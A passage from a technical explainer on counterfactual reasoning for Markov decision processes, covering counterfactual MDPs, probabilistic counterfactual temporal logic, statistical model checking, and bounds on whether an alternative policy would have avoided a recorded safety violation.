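The calculations for the light covered a single transition, but a log contains many, and a safety requirement usually concerns all of them together. In the journal version of *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025) therefore build a new MDP for the whole trajectory, the *counterfactual MDP*, whose transition probabilities at each recorded step account for the noise inferred from that step. The investigator can then use the usual methods for MDPs to calculate how likely the requirement is to hold under the alternative policy.

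### Building the counterfactual MDP

Suppose the light is required to stay on, but a faulty controller presses its switch at every step. The light starts on. At the first press the switch sticks and the light stays on, but the second press turns it off, violating the requirement. The alternative policy presses the switch only when the light is off.

The investigator first adds a time index to the state. This record contains three states, so On and Off become six, from (On, 1) to (Off, 3). She needs the index because the probabilities in an MDP may depend only on the state and the action, but the noise differs from step to step. Pressing the switch with the light on left it on the first time and turned it off the second time. With the index in the state, the probabilities can change over time. The new MDP always starts in the recorded initial state, here (On, 1).

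Next she infers the noise behind each recorded transition. The model assumes that the noise at different steps is independent, so she can infer each step's noise from that step's state, action and next state alone. She then uses the inferred noise to calculate the probability of every next state from every state and action, including combinations that are not in the log, since the alternative policy may reach them. Each of these transitions moves the index forward by one.

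At the last index there is no recorded transition left from which to infer noise. From there on she uses the ordinary probabilities of the original MDP, and the index stays where it is. For a record τ with n states, the complete rule is

P_τ((s′, i′) | (s, i), a) =

- Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) if i < n and i′ = i + 1
- P(s′ | s, a) if i = i′ = n
- 0 otherwise

where P is the original transition probability and Pᵢ is the one calculated with the noise inferred from step i. Kazemi and colleagues obtain Pᵢ from the Gumbel-max model, while *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* replaces each such number with an interval that allows for other causal models.

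For the light, the rule gives these probabilities that the next state is Off:

| State and action | Recorded step 1 (stayed on) | Recorded step 2 (went off) | After the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, press | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| On, nothing | 0 | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| Off, press | 0 | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| Off, nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The first column contains only zeros because the recorded outcome was so unlikely. The light stayed on although pressing the switch left On a probability of only 0.1. No other combination of state and action makes On less likely than that, so by counterfactual stability the same noise leads to On from all of them. (The two rows for a light that is already off depend on the choice of On and Off as the outcomes, rather than "change" and "no change". They don't affect the safety question here, since by then the light has already broken the requirement.)

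Under the alternative policy, the controller does nothing at (On, 1) and the light stays on with probability 1. It does nothing again at (On, 2), and the light stays on with probability 8/9. The policy would therefore have avoided the violation with probability 8/9, or about 0.89. Re-simulating the policy from the same start instead gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Under the observed policy, the counterfactual MDP reproduces the recorded path with probability 1. In the example, pressing leads from (On, 1) to On and from (On, 2) to Off, both with certainty. The result holds for any recorded path because abduction keeps only noise that turns each recorded state and action into the recorded next state. A run that starts in the recorded initial state and follows the observed policy therefore stays on the path at every step.

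As with the robot, a match with the record confirms the program but not the model behind it. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* considers an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, and proves that the recorded transition gets probability 1 whichever values in those intervals are correct. If the switch really sticks 30 per cent of the time and not 10, the 8/9 is wrong even though the program still reproduces the record exactly.

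### Putting the question in a formal language

Engineers state requirements in *temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on how a system behaves over time. The usual versions apply to a system with one fixed controller. With Kazemi and Paoletti's extension, PCFTL (probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic), we can ask whether the requirement would have held with probability at least p if we had switched policy t steps before the end of the record.

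In symbols this is

I@t . P≥p(φ)

I is the intervention, which replaces the observed policy π with the alternative π′. "@t" gives the switching time, counted back from the end of the record, "P≥p" sets the required probability, and φ is the requirement. The most common operators in φ are G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"), each with a range of time steps. For example, "G[0,20] signal < threshold" means a signal stays below its threshold from now through the next 20 steps.

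For the light, the question is I@2 . P≥p(G[0,2] On). The probability is 8/9, so the formula is true for p = 0.85 and false for p = 0.9.

The time range in φ starts at the switch. If the investigator moves the switch from two steps before the end of the record to one step before it, she must also shorten the range from [0,2] to [0,1]. Otherwise the formula includes a step that has not happened yet.

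If t is 0, the switch happens now and nothing in the record comes after it, so the formula concerns only the future under the new policy. If the policy also stays the same, the formula reduces to the standard probability operator of PCTL*, an established logic for random systems. PCFTL contains all of PCTL* and can also express counterfactuals. PCTL* cannot, because its formulas are evaluated in the current state and a counterfactual also depends on the path that led there.

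Another operator, Δ, compares two policies by subtracting one probability from the other. Kazemi and Paoletti also combine formulas into a "regret monitor" of the form "if the observed policy's probability of meeting the requirement was below p, then the alternative's would have been at least p." This form can mislead someone who uses the monitor as an alarm, because an "if … then" statement is also true whenever its first part is false. The monitor therefore returns "true" for every run in which the observed policy's probability was at least p, whatever the alternative would have done.

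*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) also combines temporal and counterfactual operators, but without probabilities. It selects the imagined runs by their similarity to the recorded one rather than by shared noise.

### When to switch

Investigators often switch policies at the start of the record, but they can switch at any later step before the violation. Everything before the switch then stays as recorded, and the counterfactual MDP covers only the transitions after it.

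The robot example shows how much this choice can matter. The table shows the results of switching at different steps to the earlier policy that retreats only once the second coordinate reaches 1.5.

| Switch to this policy | Path after the switch | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps before the end | [0.1, 0], [0.8, 1.25], [1.3, 2.1] | yes |
| 2 steps before the end | [0.8, 1.75], [0.9, 1.9] | no |
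| 1 step before the end | [0.9, 1.9] | no |

When the policy controls the robot from the start, it fails because the robot is too low at the third step to begin the retreat. If the policy had taken over later, the observed policy would have left the robot higher up, and the robot would have retreated in time.

Whether another policy would have avoided the violation depends on when the switch to it happens, and an earlier switch isn't always better. The right time depends on the investigator's question. If she wants to know whether the operator should have installed a different controller before the run, she should switch at the start. If she is evaluating a backup controller that takes over when the system gets into trouble, she should switch at the step where it would have taken over.

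### Past the end of the record

Logs often stop before the period that a requirement covers. Suppose the light's log had ended after the first press, when the switch stuck. The observed policy kept the light on, and the alternative would also have kept it on with probability 1, so the two policies are equally safe over the logged period.

If the requirement covers one more step, the controller presses the switch again under the observed policy, and the light stays on with probability 0.1. Under the alternative policy, it does nothing, and the light stays on with probability 0.9. The faulty controller's first press left the light on only because the switch happened to stick, and there is no evidence that it will stick again.

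Kazemi and colleagues designed their counterfactual MDP for such cases, which is why it returns to the ordinary probabilities when the record ends. Each policy then continues from the state it has reached, which may differ between the two. The earlier counterfactual MDP in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* also has transition probabilities that change with time, but it ends with the record, so the two controllers would get equal ratings.

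Extending the requirement past the end of the record can mislead when the record already contains a violation. In the full record, where the light goes off at the second press, the alternative policy avoids the violation with probability 8/9. If the requirement covers one more step, this drops to 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8, because it now includes the unrelated risk that the light will go off by itself later. An investigator who wants to know whether the alternative would have prevented the recorded violation should end the requirement with the record. If she is choosing between controllers that will keep running, the longer period is more useful, but she should report the two factors separately.

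Returning to ordinary probabilities also assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. If the switch stuck because it is rusty, it is likely to stick again, and the 0.1 for the faulty controller is too low.

### Estimating the probability

For two states and two steps, multiplying the probabilities by hand is enough. Exact calculation is also possible in principle for larger systems. Once the investigator fixes a policy, the counterfactual MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves at random without any choices, and standard algorithms can calculate the probability that such a chain satisfies a formula. Kazemi and colleagues prove that this works for PCFTL but leave efficient exact algorithms to later work. Instead they use *statistical model checking*, in which a computer samples many paths from the counterfactual MDP, checks the requirement on each and draws a conclusion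 from the results. When using this method, they exclude formulas with one counterfactual inside another, because the number of samples would grow exponentially with the depth of nesting.

The number of samples depends on whether the investigator needs a yes-or-no verdict or an estimate of the probability. For a verdict, Kazemi and colleagues use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which processes the sampled paths one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

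Take the question whether the probability is at least 0.9. If the true value were exactly 0.9, no number of samples could reliably settle the matter, so the investigator chooses a margin, for example 0.02, and tests whether the probability is at least 0.92 or at most 0.88. Between these values she accepts either answer. The computer then calculates how much better 0.88 explains the results than 0.92. With d successes in m sampled paths, the ratio is

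(0.88ᵈ × 0.12ᵐ⁻ᵈ) / (0.92ᵈ × 0.08ᵐ⁻ᵈ)

Each path that satisfies the requirement multiplies this ratio by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96, and each path that fails multiplies it by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5. In their experiments, Kazemi and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent chance of a wrong "no" and a 20 per cent chance of a wrong "yes". With these error rates, the test returns "no" when the ratio reaches 0.8/0.05 = 16, and "yes" when it falls to 0.2/0.95, about 0.21. Seven failures in a row are enough for a "no", but a "yes" takes at least 36 successes.

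For a safety verdict, the investigator should swap these error rates so that a wrong "yes" is rarer than a wrong "no", because a wrong "yes" means she approves a repair that would have failed too often. For the light, the correct answer is "no" because 8/9 is below 0.9, but the test may give either answer because 8/9 falls within the margin, between 0.88 and 0.92.

If she wants to report the probability itself, she can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. For an error of at most δ with confidence 1 − α, she needs

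n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

samples, rounded up. An error of 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence takes ln(40)/0.0008, or 4,612 samples. Halving the error takes four times as many. The formula is cautious because it has to work for every possible probability. For a value near 0.9, the usual normal approximation gives the same precision with fewer than 900 samples.

The 0.02 covers only sampling error. If the transition probabilities or the noise mechanism are wrong, drawing more samples will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the modeling error.

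To compare two policies, the investigator could estimate each probability separately and subtract. Kazemi and colleagues instead run both policies on the same noise draws and average the differences, each of which is 1, 0 or −1. This is more precise because in many draws both policies avoid the violation or both fail to, so the difference is zero. Suppose one repair avoids the violation in 90 per cent of draws and another in 80 per cent. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If the second repair works only in draws where the first does, shared draws give a difference of 1 in 10 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.09. The investigator then gets the same precision from about a third of the samples. Hoeffding's formula doesn't reflect this gain because it uses only the range of possible values. That range is twice as wide for a difference,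 so the formula requires 18,445 samples.

Shared noise doesn't affect the comparison between an alternative policy and the observed policy on a recorded violation. The observed policy fails in every draw by construction, so the difference between the two depends only on the alternative's result.

### Two experiments in grid worlds

Kazemi and Paoletti first tried the method on a four-by-four grid. The agent moves one square at a time and must reach a goal within ten steps without entering an unsafe area. With probability 0.1, a random disturbance replaces the intended move with another. They made the observed policy less safe by hand and used the optimal policy for the grid as the alternative. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they generated 100 paths with the observed policy and used 20 noise samples to estimate what the optimal policy would have done in the same circumstances.

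Histograms of the results show clearly higher success rates for the optimal policy than for the observed one. The optimal policy's success rates were lower when the switch came one step later, as expected, because an unsafe policy had already made the first move. A third version used records of only two states, so most of each run lay beyond the record.

We can learn little about individual violations from these results, because each success rate is an average over 100 recorded paths, including safe ones. Buesing and colleagues proved that such an average equals the alternative policy's success rate in ordinary simulation, so simulating the optimal policy, without inferring any noise, would also have shown that it does better. The results do not include how many of the recorded violations the optimal policy would have avoided. The 20 noise samples are also too few to judge a single path,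 because the standard error of the estimate for one path can be as large as 0.11.

Kazemi and Paoletti used the same relation as a check. They compared the averaged counterfactual results with direct simulations of the optimal policy, and the two histograms were indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the sampling works as intended, but not that the Gumbel-max model gives the right answer for a particular run, because every causal model that matches the MDP's transition probabilities would pass this check.

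The second experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated worlds in which an agent has to complete a task. Each of four worlds had two neural networks trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The observed policy came from a network trained for 10 million steps, and the alternative policy came from one trained for only 200. The runs lasted 50 steps, and the requirement was to complete the task with probability at least 0.9. The alternative policy took over either at the start or after ten steps.

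| World | Task | Samples for the good policy ("yes") | Samples for the poor policy, from the start ("no") | Samples for the poor policy, after ten steps ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reach the goal | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| DoorKey | find a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| GoToDoor | reach the door of a given colour | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| Fetch | pick up an object and bring it to the goal | 75 | 25 | 50 |

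The good policy passed in all four worlds and the poor one failed in all four, at both switching times. A separate test checked whether the poor policy would have improved the chance of success, and the result was "no" each time, after 50 to 100 samples. No result required more than 125 samples. The "no" results required fewer because a failure counts for more than a success when the threshold is as high as 0.9.

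The experiment shows that the method can handle neural policies and tasks with several stages, and that clear cases need few samples. But the difference between the policies was so large that re-simulation would almost certainly have given the same verdicts. Kazemi and Paoletti also knew the MDP in both experiments, whereas someone investigating a real accident usually has to estimate it.

The MiniGrid experiment is also the reverse of an accident investigation. The observed policy was good, the alternative was bad, and the requirement was to reach a goal, not to avoid danger. The experiment therefore tested the method on whether a poor policy would have turned a success into a failure. It did not test whether the method can identify which repair would have prevented a recorded violation. That test would require records of real failures, several plausible repairs and a simulator that saves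 its random noise, so that researchers could replay each repair under the original conditions and compare the result with the prediction.

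## Why can models that fit the data equally well disagree about the violation?

Kazemi and Paoletti knew every transition probability in their grid worlds, and their averages were correct. But an investigator can't work out from transition probabilities alone whether another action would have avoided a particular violation. They give only how often each outcome follows each action. The answer depends on which outcome each action would have produced in the same circumstances, and no experiment can show that, because each event happens under only one action.

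Suppose a cart on a slippery warehouse floor always stops in one of four bays. People work in bay 2, so the cart must never stop there. The controller can brake late or early, and engineers have tested both so often that they know the exact probability of stopping in each bay.

| Action | Bay 1 | Bay 2 | Bay 3 | Bay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Brake early | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

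On the recorded run the controller braked late and the cart stopped in bay 2. Would early braking have kept it out?

Early and late braking each lead to bay 2 in a quarter of all circumstances. If it is the same quarter for both, early braking would not have avoided the violation. If the two quarters don't overlap, early braking would have avoided every violation that late braking caused, including this one, but would have caused just as many in runs where late braking was safe. Test drives can measure how often each action leads to bay 2. To measure the overlap, someone would have to send the cart across the floor twice in identical circumstances, once braking early and once braking late.

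### Four bays in different orders

The probabilities come from Oberst and Sontag, who use them to show that a fully specified MDP does not determine what would have happened. One way to represent the circumstances is the interval method used for the patient. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into one interval per bay, each as wide as that bay's probability, and the bay chosen is the one whose interval contains a random number U.

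If the modeller arranges the bays in the order 1-2-3-4, late braking leads to bay 2 when U is between 0.25 and 0.5. The cart braked late and stopped in bay 2, so U must lie in that range. Under early braking, no value of U leads to bay 1, values up to 0.25 lead to bay 2, and values from 0.25 to 0.5 lead to bay 3, so the cart would have stopped in bay 3. If the order is 2-1-3-4, values up to 0.25 lead to bay 2 under both actions, so the cart would have stopped in bay 2 again.

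| Mechanism | Bay after early braking | Probability that the violation is avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1-2-3-4 | 3 | 1 |
| Intervals in the order 1-2-4-3 | 4 | 1 |
| Intervals in the order 3-2-1-4 | 2 or 4 | 0.2 |
| Intervals in the order 2-1-3-4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max model | 2 or 4 | 0.23 |

In the Gumbel-max model, only bay 4 can overtake bay 2 in the race between countdowns, and it does so with probability 1 − 1/1.3 = 3/13, or about 0.23. All five mechanisms reproduce the probabilities for both actions exactly, so no number of further test drives would distinguish between them.

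Oberst and Sontag find the order 1-2-3-4 unintuitive. It moves the cart from bay 2 to bay 3, although early braking makes bay 3 less likely and leaves bay 2 as likely as before. Counterfactual stability rules this out, but the orders 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4 both satisfy it for these two actions, and the probability of avoiding the violation is 1 under one order and 0 under the other. An investigator who reports 0.23 therefore gets that figure from the Gumbel noise, since 0 and 1 are also consistent with the data and with stability.

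### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three layers. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to the activities of seeing, doing and imagining. For the cart, the questions are:

- **Association:** among the logged runs with late braking, how many ended in bay 2?
- **Intervention:** if engineers make the controller brake early, how often will the cart end in bay 2?
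- **Counterfactual:** given that the controller braked late and the cart ended in bay 2, would early braking have kept it out?

Engineers can estimate associations correctly from logs and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention, as with the driver who brakes whenever he feels a gust coming. Test drives in which the engineers assign the action remove this problem. The transition probabilities in the table describe what happens under assigned actions, so they already contain everything that experiments on single runs can provide.

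Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is generally not enough. Under their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, data from one layer leave questions at higher layers open for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all". *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the corresponding rule that answering a question requires information from its own layer or a higher one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that a model able to answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and observations. For example, if the investigator somehow knew how often each combination of outcomes under late and early braking occurs, she could add up the cases and recover every number in the table.

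Some counterfactual questions can still be answered despite the theorem. If bay 1 had been the forbidden one and the cart had stopped there, the verdict would be "avoided" under every mechanism, because early braking never leads to bay 1. An investigator who knows the mechanism can answer the other questions too. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields where scientists may know it well enough to find the answer by simulation.

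### Continuous states have the same problem

Models that fit the data equally well can also disagree about the robot from the beginning. Each of its recorded transitions could have come from only one noise value, but that value depends on the transition equation, and other equations fit the same data.

Keep the equation Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Aₜ + Uₜ for every action except the gentle climb [0, 0.5]. For that action, let the noise change sign:

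Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Aₜ − Uₜ

If the noise is symmetric around zero, like the Gaussian noise used earlier, −Uₜ has the same distribution as Uₜ, so every state and action gives the same distribution of next states as before. The new equation also matches noise values and next states one to one, so abduction still returns a single noise value at each step. Because the recorded run doesn't contain the gentle climb, abduction returns the same values as in the first table, which are [0.1, −0.5], [−0.3, 0.25] and [0.5, 0.35].

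Now the investigator changes only the first action, from [0, 1] to [0, 0.5]. With the original equation the robot ended at [1.3, 1.6], which is safe. With the sign change it goes through

[0, 0] + [0, 0.5] − [0.1, −0.5] = [−0.1, 1]

[−0.1, 1] + [1, 1] + [−0.3, 0.25] = [0.6, 2.25]

[0.6, 2.25] + [0, 0] + [0.5, 0.35] = [1.1, 2.6]

and ends in the forbidden region. The disturbance that held the robot down by 0.5 in the recorded run lifts it by 0.5 here.

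An engineer would probably reject the sign change if the disturbance is a gust of wind, since wind does not reverse when a motor runs at half power. She knows this from physics and could not have learned it from the transition data. She may be less confident if the disturbance comes from a badly fitted wheel, which could pull one way at full power and the other way at half power.

A reversal is only one possibility. When the two coordinates have independent Gaussian noise of equal size, the noise under the gentle climb can be rotated by any angle without changing its distribution. After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the robot ends at [1.7, 2.2], which is unsafe. After a quarter-turn clockwise, it ends at [0.7, 2.0], which is safe.

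Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) give an even smaller example in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*. The noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. With the action on, the outcome is U in both models. With the action off, it is U − 1 in the first model and −U in the second, and both are uniform between −1 and 0. Suppose the action was off and the outcome was −0.2. Then U was 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, so switching the action on would have produced an outcome of 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

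In statistical terms, the counterfactual outcome is not *identifiable*. A quantity is identifiable if all causal models consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions give the same answer for it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, with some smoothness, counterfactuals are identifiable when the outcome and the noise are single numbers and more noise means a higher outcome under every action. The model with −U does not meet the condition that more noise means a higher outcome. When the conditions hold, each outcome keeps its rank when the action changes. For example, an outcome of −0.2 is higher than 80 per cent of the outcomes with the action off, so its counterpart is 0.8, which is higher than 80 per cent of the outcomes with the action on.

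When the noise has several dimensions, counterfactuals are provably unidentifiable, because there is a general way to construct models that fit the same data but disagree about them. *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (2023) reaches a similar result for models that drop the assumption that a higher noise value means a higher outcome. Neither requiring smooth equations nor adding experimental data restores identifiability.

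Some differences between models don't affect their counterfactuals. For one-to-one equations, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that two models agree on all counterfactuals exactly when a single rule, the same for all values of the outcome's causes, converts the noise of one into the noise of the other. If an engineer reverses the sign of every gust and adjusts the equation for every action to match, the noise is only relabelled and the counterfactuals stay the same. But reversing the sign for the gentle climb alone changes which of its outcomes is paired with each outcome of the other actions, so the counterfactuals can change. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) uses a related condition to prove identifiability for a class of invertible models in which more noise need not always push the outcome in the same direction. The investigator still has to justify such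 a condition from what she knows about the system, because it links outcomes under different actions.

### How far apart can the answers be?

A safety requirement sorts all outcomes into two kinds, violation or no violation. With only two outcomes, a simple formula gives the range of possible answers. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; originally 2000) derives it for the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that an event would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here, it is the probability that the alternative action would have avoided the recorded violation.

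Let p be the probability of a violation under the recorded action and q the probability under the alternative. If the choice of action did not depend on the hidden factors, the probability of necessity PN satisfies

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.2. Then, of 100 equally likely sets of circumstances, 30 lead to a violation under the recorded action and 20 under the alternative. The formula follows from how much these two groups can overlap.

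| Assumption about overlap | Violation under both | Only under the recorded action | Only under the alternative | Under neither | Violations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10 of 30 |
| As if independent | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 24 of 30 |
| None | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 of 30 |

The probability of avoidance therefore lies between 1/3 and 1. Tian and Pearl prove that such bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

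The independent case gives 0.8, the same result as re-simulating the alternative with fresh noise. So an investigator who uses re-simulation for the recorded run makes the causal assumption that what happened under one action carries no information about what would have happened under the other.

Binary monotonicity is the assumption that the safer action never causes a violation that the riskier one would have avoided. The fourth column must then be zero and the overlap as large as possible, which gives a probability of avoidance of 1/3. This assumption always gives the lowest probability of avoidance that the data allow, so it is cautious for approving a repair but lenient towards the observed policy for establishing blame. It is easiest to defend when the alternative is a milder version of the same action, such as driving the same route more slowly. It is doubtful when the alternative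 is to swerve instead of brake, because swerving may well cause accidents of its own.

The two probabilities determine how much the choice of model matters. For the light that went off after the controller pressed the switch, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so the probability of avoidance is between 8/9 and 1 under any model. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the range is 0.375 to 0.625. The upper limit is 0.625 because an alternative that is safe in 50 of 100 cases can prevent at most 50 of the 80 violations. For the cart, both probabilities are 0.25, and the range is 0 to 1.

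Courts have long used the lower bound, usually without calling it that. It equals 1 − q/p, where p/q is the relative risk in epidemiology. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible, a rule they call conservative. Above 2, the probability of necessity is more than one half, so the harm was "more probable than not" due to the exposure. In the example above, the relative risk is only 1.5, yet the alternative might have avoided every violation.

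An investigator who cares about how severe the outcome was, and not just whether a violation occurred, needs bounds for more than two outcome categories. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) provides bounds for ordered outcomes, which reduce to Tian and Pearl's formula when there are only two categories. Bounds for a whole trajectory are harder to calculate because the possible counterfactual outcomes at each step affect which states the alternative policy reaches.

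### Does a logged seed settle the matter?

If the violation happened in a simulation, the investigator may not need to infer the noise. A program generates its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. If the log includes the seed, she can regenerate the exact numbers, replace the policy and run the program again. She also knows the mechanism, because it is the program's code.

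The answer still depends on how the code uses the numbers. Programs often choose a discrete outcome with the interval method, going through the outcomes in their stored order. A program that stores the four bays in the order 1-2-3-4 would report that early braking always avoids a violation caused by late braking, but if the list were re-sorted to 2-1-3-4, it would report that early braking never does. All the frequencies stay the same, so the usual tests of a simulator would not detect the change. Kazemi and Paoletti describe this sensitivity to state order as a drawback of the interval method.

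Two runs with the same seed can also give the robot different disturbances if one policy uses an extra random number. Suppose the simulator takes its disturbances from a single sequence that begins 0.1, −0.5, −0.3, 0.25, 0.5, 0.35. The alternative policy starts by taking an extra sensor reading, and the simulator uses the first number, 0.1, for the error in that reading. The disturbances then start from the second number and become [−0.5, −0.3], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.35, x], where x is the next number in the sequence. With the actions [0, 0.5], [1, 1] and [0, 0], the robot ends at [1.1, 1.7 + x], which is unsafe if x is 0.3 or more. With the original disturbances, it would have ended safely at [1.3, 1.6].

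Programmers can prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence and tying each number to a time step. They can also re-run the analysis with the outcomes stored in different orders. If the verdict changes, it is an artifact of the code and not evidence about the cart or robot being modeled. A violation on a real warehouse floor has no random seed to log.

### Dawid's objection and the replies

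If one analyst can report 0 and another 1 from the same data, it is fair to ask whether they should report anything. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 against basing causal inference on counterfactual assumptions that no data can test. Bareinboim and colleagues cite him as doubting that the counterfactual layer is meaningful.

For the cart, the objection is that no finding could show that an analyst had chosen the wrong overlap. The analyst also assumes that there was a definite bay in which the cart would have stopped. Someone choosing a policy for future runs doesn't need to assume an overlap or a definite bay.

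Bareinboim and colleagues reply that anyone who accepts a structural causal model as a description of the system has already accepted the counterfactual layer. The equations and the noise determine where the cart would have stopped, whether or not anyone can find out. For anyone who accepts such a model, this answers the charge that the question is meaningless, but it does not help an investigator choose between the orders 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4.

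Tian and Pearl show that data can restrict the answer, sometimes to a single value. They invent a lawsuit in which a drug manufacturer dismisses counterfactual claims about a dead patient as "purely metaphysical". In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it, a small difference that seems to favour the manufacturer. The data also cover patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Among these, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died.

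According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. Twenty-eight non-users died, so none of the users would have died without the drug. Apart from sampling error, the drug therefore certainly killed the two users who died, and this conclusion does not require assuming monotonicity. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. The argument also works only because the patients' choices were related to their hidden condition. A human operator's choices might provide similar clues, but the choices of a controller that reads only the logged state do not.

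Some counterfactual claims also become predictions that an experiment can test. Another of Tian and Pearl's patients has survived without the drug and wonders whether to start taking it. If his susceptibility stays the same, his risk from starting now equals the risk he would have faced had he taken it earlier, which the data place between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. Researchers could test this by giving the drug to a random sample of surviving non-users. Similarly, if a bent axle pushed the cart into bay 2, engineers can run the same cart again and brake early. Tian and Pearl consider it reasonable to assume that hidden factors stay constant for physical devices with fixed but unknown characteristics, less reasonable for economies, and wrong for quantum systems, where the randomness is intrinsic. The objection still applies if a gust of wind pushed the cart, because the gust will be gone by the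 next run.

These replies justify the question and the bounds, but they don't justify picking one number within the bounds by convention. In the example with violation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, an investigator can defend "at least one third" to anyone who accepts that hidden factors determined the outcome and did not influence the choice of action. If she writes "one third", she also has to explain why the alternative action would never have caused a violation that the recorded one avoided.

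## What can be concluded without choosing one causal model?

An investigator who can't defend a single causal model can still calculate the lowest and highest answers among compatible models. This is called *partial identification*. Tian and Pearl's formula gives these limits for one decision with two outcomes. For a trajectory, the investigator needs them for every recorded step, every state the alternative policy might reach and every possible next state. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti derive these limits in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, for systems with known transition probabilities and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the next state.

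### Every noise value as a complete table

Causal models can contain any sort of noise, so it is not obvious how to search through all of them. Junzhe Zhang, Jin Tian and Elias Bareinboim solve this by keeping only the effect of the noise. At a given step, the noise determines where the system would go from each state under each action. If two noise values lead to the same next state in every case, they are interchangeable, even if one stands for a gust of wind and the other for a worn bearing. Each noise value can therefore be treated as a table that lists the next state for every state-action pair. A causal model whose noise values are these tables is called a *canonical model*.

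With |S| states and |A| actions, a table has |S||A| entries, and each entry can be any of the |S| states. There are therefore |S|^(|S||A|) possible tables, or 3³ = 27 for three states and one action. All causal models that match the MDP use the same list of tables and differ only in the probability they assign to each one.

When the light from the earlier sections is on, only two entries matter: where pressing the switch leads and where doing nothing leads. That leaves four combinations.

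| Light after pressing | Light after doing nothing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.1 − b |
| On | Off | b |
| Off | On | 0.8 + b |
| Off | Off | 0.1 − b |

The transition probabilities fix everything except b, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If the controller pressed and the light went off, doing nothing would have kept it on with probability (0.8 + b)/0.9, which again lies between 8/9 and 1. If the controller pressed and the light stayed on, doing nothing would have kept it on with probability (0.1 − b)/0.1, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

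In general, each table u has an unknown probability θᵤ. These probabilities must add up to 1, and for every s, a and s′, the tables that lead from (s, a) to s′ must have a total probability of P(s′ | s, a). To find the counterfactual probability of s′ for an alternative state-action pair, the investigator adds up θᵤ over the tables that contain both the recorded transition and a transition from the alternative pair to s′, then divides by the probability of the recorded transition. The lowest and highest values this fraction can take under these constraints are the limits on the counterfactual probability.

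The conditions and the numerator are sums of the unknowns, so this is a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve exactly. The difficulty is its size, since a four-by-four grid with four moves has 16⁶⁴ tables, a number with 78 digits.

### Formulas in place of the linear programme

Lally and colleagues prove that the limits follow from short formulas, so nobody has to solve the linear programme. The limits for an alternative state-action pair depend only on two rows of the transition table, its own and that of the recorded pair. They show that probabilities which satisfy the conditions for each pair separately can always be combined into a single assignment that satisfies the conditions for every pair.

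Let p be the probability of the recorded transition, and let q(s′) be the probability of moving to s′ from the alternative pair. There are three cases.

**The alternative pair is the recorded pair.** The recorded next state has probability 1, as in any counterfactual MDP.

**The two pairs have no possible next state in common.** This happens when the alternative run has reached a distant part of the map. The counterfactual probability of s′ then lies between

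max(0, p + q(s′) − 1) / p and min(p, q(s′)) / p.

The reasoning about overlap is the same as for Tian and Pearl's formula. If p = 0.8 and q(s′) = 0.9, the circumstances that lead to s′ must cover at least 0.7 of the recorded 0.8, so the probability is between 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 1.

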